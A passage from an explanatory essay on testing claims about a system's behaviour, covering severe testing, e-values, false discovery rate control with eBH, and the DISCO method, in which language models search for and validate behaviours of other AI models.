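A model can meet both standards and still be wrong about why the system behaves as it does. *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)*, a post by the philosopher Deborah Mayo on the blog Error Statistics, states a minimum requirement for evidence. Data that agree with a claim are poor evidence for it if the method had practically no chance of exposing the claim's flaws.

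Mayo discusses work by the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues, who argue that many reported similarities between people and neural networks fail this requirement. In one experiment, people and networks learned to classify objects from examples. The class depended on how an object's parts were arranged, such as which part was above another. Both did well on new objects with the same arrangements. When the experimenters kept the parts but changed their arrangement, people changed their classification but the networks didn't.

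Bowers gives a second example in a comment on the post. Centaur, a behavioural model of people, predicted held-out data better than existing psychological models in 159 of 160 experiments. But when Bowers and colleagues changed the tasks, Centaur could often recall 256 digits in a memory test where people manage about seven, and it would produce correct responses with a reaction time of one millisecond. According to Bowers, *Nature* declined to publish the criticism, partly because Centaur's developers had acknowledged that it wasn't a theory and nobody should expect it to work in extreme situations. Bowers replies that limited memory is an ordinary feature of people, which a model of human memory should reproduce.

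A severe test can differ from a test of fidelity, as the screening system shows. Suppose the investigator's model accepts anyone with a licence and no fine, but the system also requires a third feature. Suppose also that a quarter of real applicants meet the two known conditions, and 99% of those have the third feature, so the model is wrong about one applicant in 400. A check on 300 random applicants would miss the mistake 47% of the time. If the investigator instead sends 18 copies of an accepted form, changing a different one of the other 18 features in each, the system is certain to reject one.

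These 18 forms are a severe test only of the claim that there are no further conditions. They wouldn't reveal whether the system also accepts some applicants without a licence. Random cases are less likely to expose any particular mistake, but they can expose mistakes that the investigator hasn't thought of.

### Evidence that accumulates across rounds

A sequential investigator needs a measure of evidence that remains valid when earlier results determine whether testing continues, such as an e-value. *E-values* (Vovk and Wang, 2019) describes e-values as the results of bets against a null hypothesis, which here is the claim that the system doesn't have the proposed behaviour. An e-value is never negative, and its average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. Someone who starts with $1 therefore can't expect to gain money by betting against a true null hypothesis, and has at most a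 1% chance of ending a bet with $100 or more.

The investigator can multiply e-values from successive rounds of fresh queries, which is like staking all the money from one bet on the next. If the null hypothesis is true, each round multiplies the total by at most 1 on average, whatever happened in earlier rounds, so the average of the product is also at most 1. The product of p-values, however, is not itself a valid p-value. Two p-values of 0.2 have a product of 0.04, but if the null hypothesis is true, two independent tests give a product that small about 17% of the time.

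Wald's test already uses e-values. In the earlier example, where 10% of verdicts are wrong, each verdict multiplies the odds by 9 or 1/9. If the favoured hypothesis is false, the average multiplier is 10% × 9 + 90% × 1/9 = 1.

When a round produces a p-value, the investigator can convert it with a calibrator such as

e = κp^(κ−1)

where κ (kappa) is a number between 0 and 1 that the investigator chooses beforehand. Under a true null hypothesis, an exact p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the average of this formula over that range is 1. If κ is 0.5, the formula becomes 0.5/√p.

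| P-value in one round | E-value |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 15.8 |
| 0.01 | 5 |
| 0.05 | 2.2 |
| 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 |

Three rounds with a p-value of 0.01 each give 5 × 5 × 5 = 125. A fourth round with a p-value of 0.5 would reduce this to 88, so rounds with weak results lower the evidence for the finding.

The investigator can stop after any round. *Generic E-Variables for Exact Sequential k-Sample Tests that allow for Optional Stopping* (2021) explains this through Ville's inequality, which limits the chance that the running product ever reaches 1/α to α when the null hypothesis is true. An investigator who waits for a product of 100 therefore has at most a 1% risk of a false finding, however many rounds that takes. *Safe Testing* (2019) distinguishes deciding whether to begin another batch from stopping in the middle of one. With calibrated p-values, the investigator has to finish each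 batch, because the p-value assumes the planned number of queries.

This freedom makes the evidence look weaker. Vovk and Wang show that the reciprocal of an e-value is a valid p-value, so a product of 125 corresponds to a p-value of 0.008. Fisher's method, which combines p-values from a fixed number of independent tests, gives about 0.0001 for the same three rounds. Multiplication also requires fresh data in each round. If two analyses of the same answers give e-values of 5 and 3, the investigator can average them to get 4 but can't multiply them to get 15.

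### Limiting the share of false findings

In a search with many hypotheses, the investigator may tolerate some false findings if they make up only a small share of the total. The false discovery rate is the expected value of that share. A procedure called eBH, the e-value version of the standard Benjamini-Hochberg correction, keeps it below a chosen limit α. With K hypotheses, the investigator reports the k findings with the largest e-values, where k is the largest number for which all k of those e-values are at least

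K / (kα)

The table applies this to 20 hypotheses and a 10% limit. The last column shows how many rounds with a p-value of 0.01 each finding needs.

| Number of findings | E-value that each needs | Rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 4 |
| 2 | 100 | 3 |
| 5 | 40 | 3 |
| 10 | 20 | 2 |

A product of 125 is therefore too low for a lone finding but more than enough if four others also reach 40.

The rule works because each false finding in a report of k findings makes up 1/k of the report. The report includes a finding only if its e-value e is at least K/(kα), so 1/k is at most αe/K. The e-value of a nonexistent behaviour averages at most 1, so each such behaviour adds at most α/K to the expected share of false findings. Even if all K behaviours are nonexistent, the total is at most α. The hypotheses don't need to be independent, which helps when an investigator tests several versions of the same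 idea.

### Language models as investigators

Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, apply these methods to language models that investigate other AI models. They define behaviour discovery as identifying patterns in a system's behaviour, rather than single examples, within a fixed number of queries. For instance, they found that one of Google's image models produces orange cats more often when prompted for gentle cats than for aggressive ones.

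The Google DeepMind researchers tested five existing methods in which a language model proposes patterns without statistical tests. One task was to find dishes for which a model writes longer recipes in French than in English, and another was to find when an image model draws mostly right-handed people. Averaged over all the tasks, the methods had false discovery rates of about 0.4 to 0.95, with rates for single tasks ranging from 0.08 to 1. The method that asked the system about its own behaviour did especially badly. It produced the claim that an image model succeeded less than 90% of the time at mirroring complicated patterns or patterns on non-white backgrounds, but the model succeeded in 99 of 100 fresh tests.

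Nobody has a complete list of these models' true behaviours, so Madras and colleagues tried to replicate each finding with 100 fresh queries. Testing for a nonexistent behaviour gives a p-value above 0.5 about half the time, so they estimated the number of false findings as roughly twice the number of p-values above 0.5. The same language model made the discoveries and ran the replications, so a replicated finding may depend on how that model writes its prompts.

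They then added eBH to each method, with a 10% limit on the false discovery rate, and used half the queries to propose patterns and half to test them. This reduced the rate to around the limit, although it stayed higher on some image tasks, possibly because some hypotheses were too vague to test properly. It also reduced the number of true discoveries by an average of 36%.

### What DISCO recovers and assumes

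Part of this loss occurs because eBH requires the investigator to fix K beforehand. An investigator who allows for 30 hypotheses but tests only ten needs e-values three times as high as if K had been set to ten. Setting K afterwards to the number actually tested is not safe in general, because if the investigator stops adding hypotheses after a lucky result, K will tend to be small just when a false finding has a large e-value.

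Madras and colleagues' own method, DISCO, restricts the search so that it can use the actual number. In each round, a language model proposes a new hypothesis or returns to an old one, and DISCO tests it on a fresh batch of queries and updates its e-value. The language model doesn't see the system's answers, only whether the evidence for each hypothesis is weak, moderate or strong. DISCO stops testing a hypothesis after three batches, or sooner if its e-value reaches 50. These restrictions let the researchers calculate, by simulation, how large a nonexistent behaviour's e-value is likely to be, and adjust the final threshold accordingly.

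The table compares DISCO with an uncorrected investigator that keeps a log of all its queries, the same investigator with eBH, and a method that resembles DISCO but fixes K beforehand.

| Method | True findings, text tasks | False discovery rate, text tasks | True findings, image tasks | False discovery rate, image tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected investigator | 4.0 | 27% | 3.5 | 53% |
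| Investigator with eBH | 3.0 | 2% | 2.4 | 10% |
| Similar to DISCO, with fixed K | 4.4 | 1% | 4.1 | Below 1% |
| DISCO | 7.1 | Below 1% | 6.9 | 1% |

DISCO made over 60% more true discoveries than the similar method with a fixed K. The comparison with the uncorrected investigator is less informative, because the researchers capped the number of findings it could report. On one task, finding the conditions under which an image model can complete a symmetrical pattern, DISCO made only about one true discovery per run, compared with 2.25 for the uncorrected investigator.

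The DISCO figures combine a restricted version with one in which the language model could see the answers and exact e-values, but which had a weaker guarantee. The restricted version made more true discoveries on the text tasks (8.9 compared with 5.3) and about as many on the image tasks, so hiding the answers didn't harm the search.

A simpler rule reports any behaviour whose e-value reaches 10, regardless of the number of hypotheses. It also produced few false findings on these tasks, but it exceeded the limit in a simulated search where real patterns were rare.

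DISCO's guarantee assumes that the system doesn't change or remember earlier queries, so it wouldn't cover an assistant that keeps notes on its user. The researchers must also know how the p-values are distributed when a behaviour doesn't exist. Even then, the version of the guarantee used in these experiments fails if a nonexistent behaviour reaches an e-value of 50, which had about a 3% chance in each run.

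### What validation costs

When Madras and colleagues added eBH to the existing methods, validation used half the queries, leaving 450 of the 900 on the recipe task for the search. DISCO has no separate validation stage, because each batch both guides the search and counts as evidence. But testing in batches limits the number of hypotheses, and with 900 queries in batches of 30, DISCO can test at most 30 hypotheses.

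Independent replication can take more queries than the search. On the handedness task, DISCO made about 13 discoveries with 400 queries. Replicating them all, with 100 fresh queries each, took about 1,300 more.

By the rule of three, an investigator needs about 300 fresh random cases to show that a model of a system's whole behaviour has at least 99% fidelity, however few queries the search took. Bisection can find the right cut-off among 1,024 with ten queries, but validation would bring the total to 310. A fixed design of 1,023 queries tests every score and needs no validation. Validation therefore reduces the advantage of sequential testing from about 100-fold to about threefold.

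The saving remains large when the system has many more possible inputs. In the parcel example, 300 of the 346 quotes were for validation, but all 346 were still less than 1% of the 100,000 combinations. If any of the 300 predictions is wrong, the investigator can use that case to revise the model, but then needs new cases to validate the revision.
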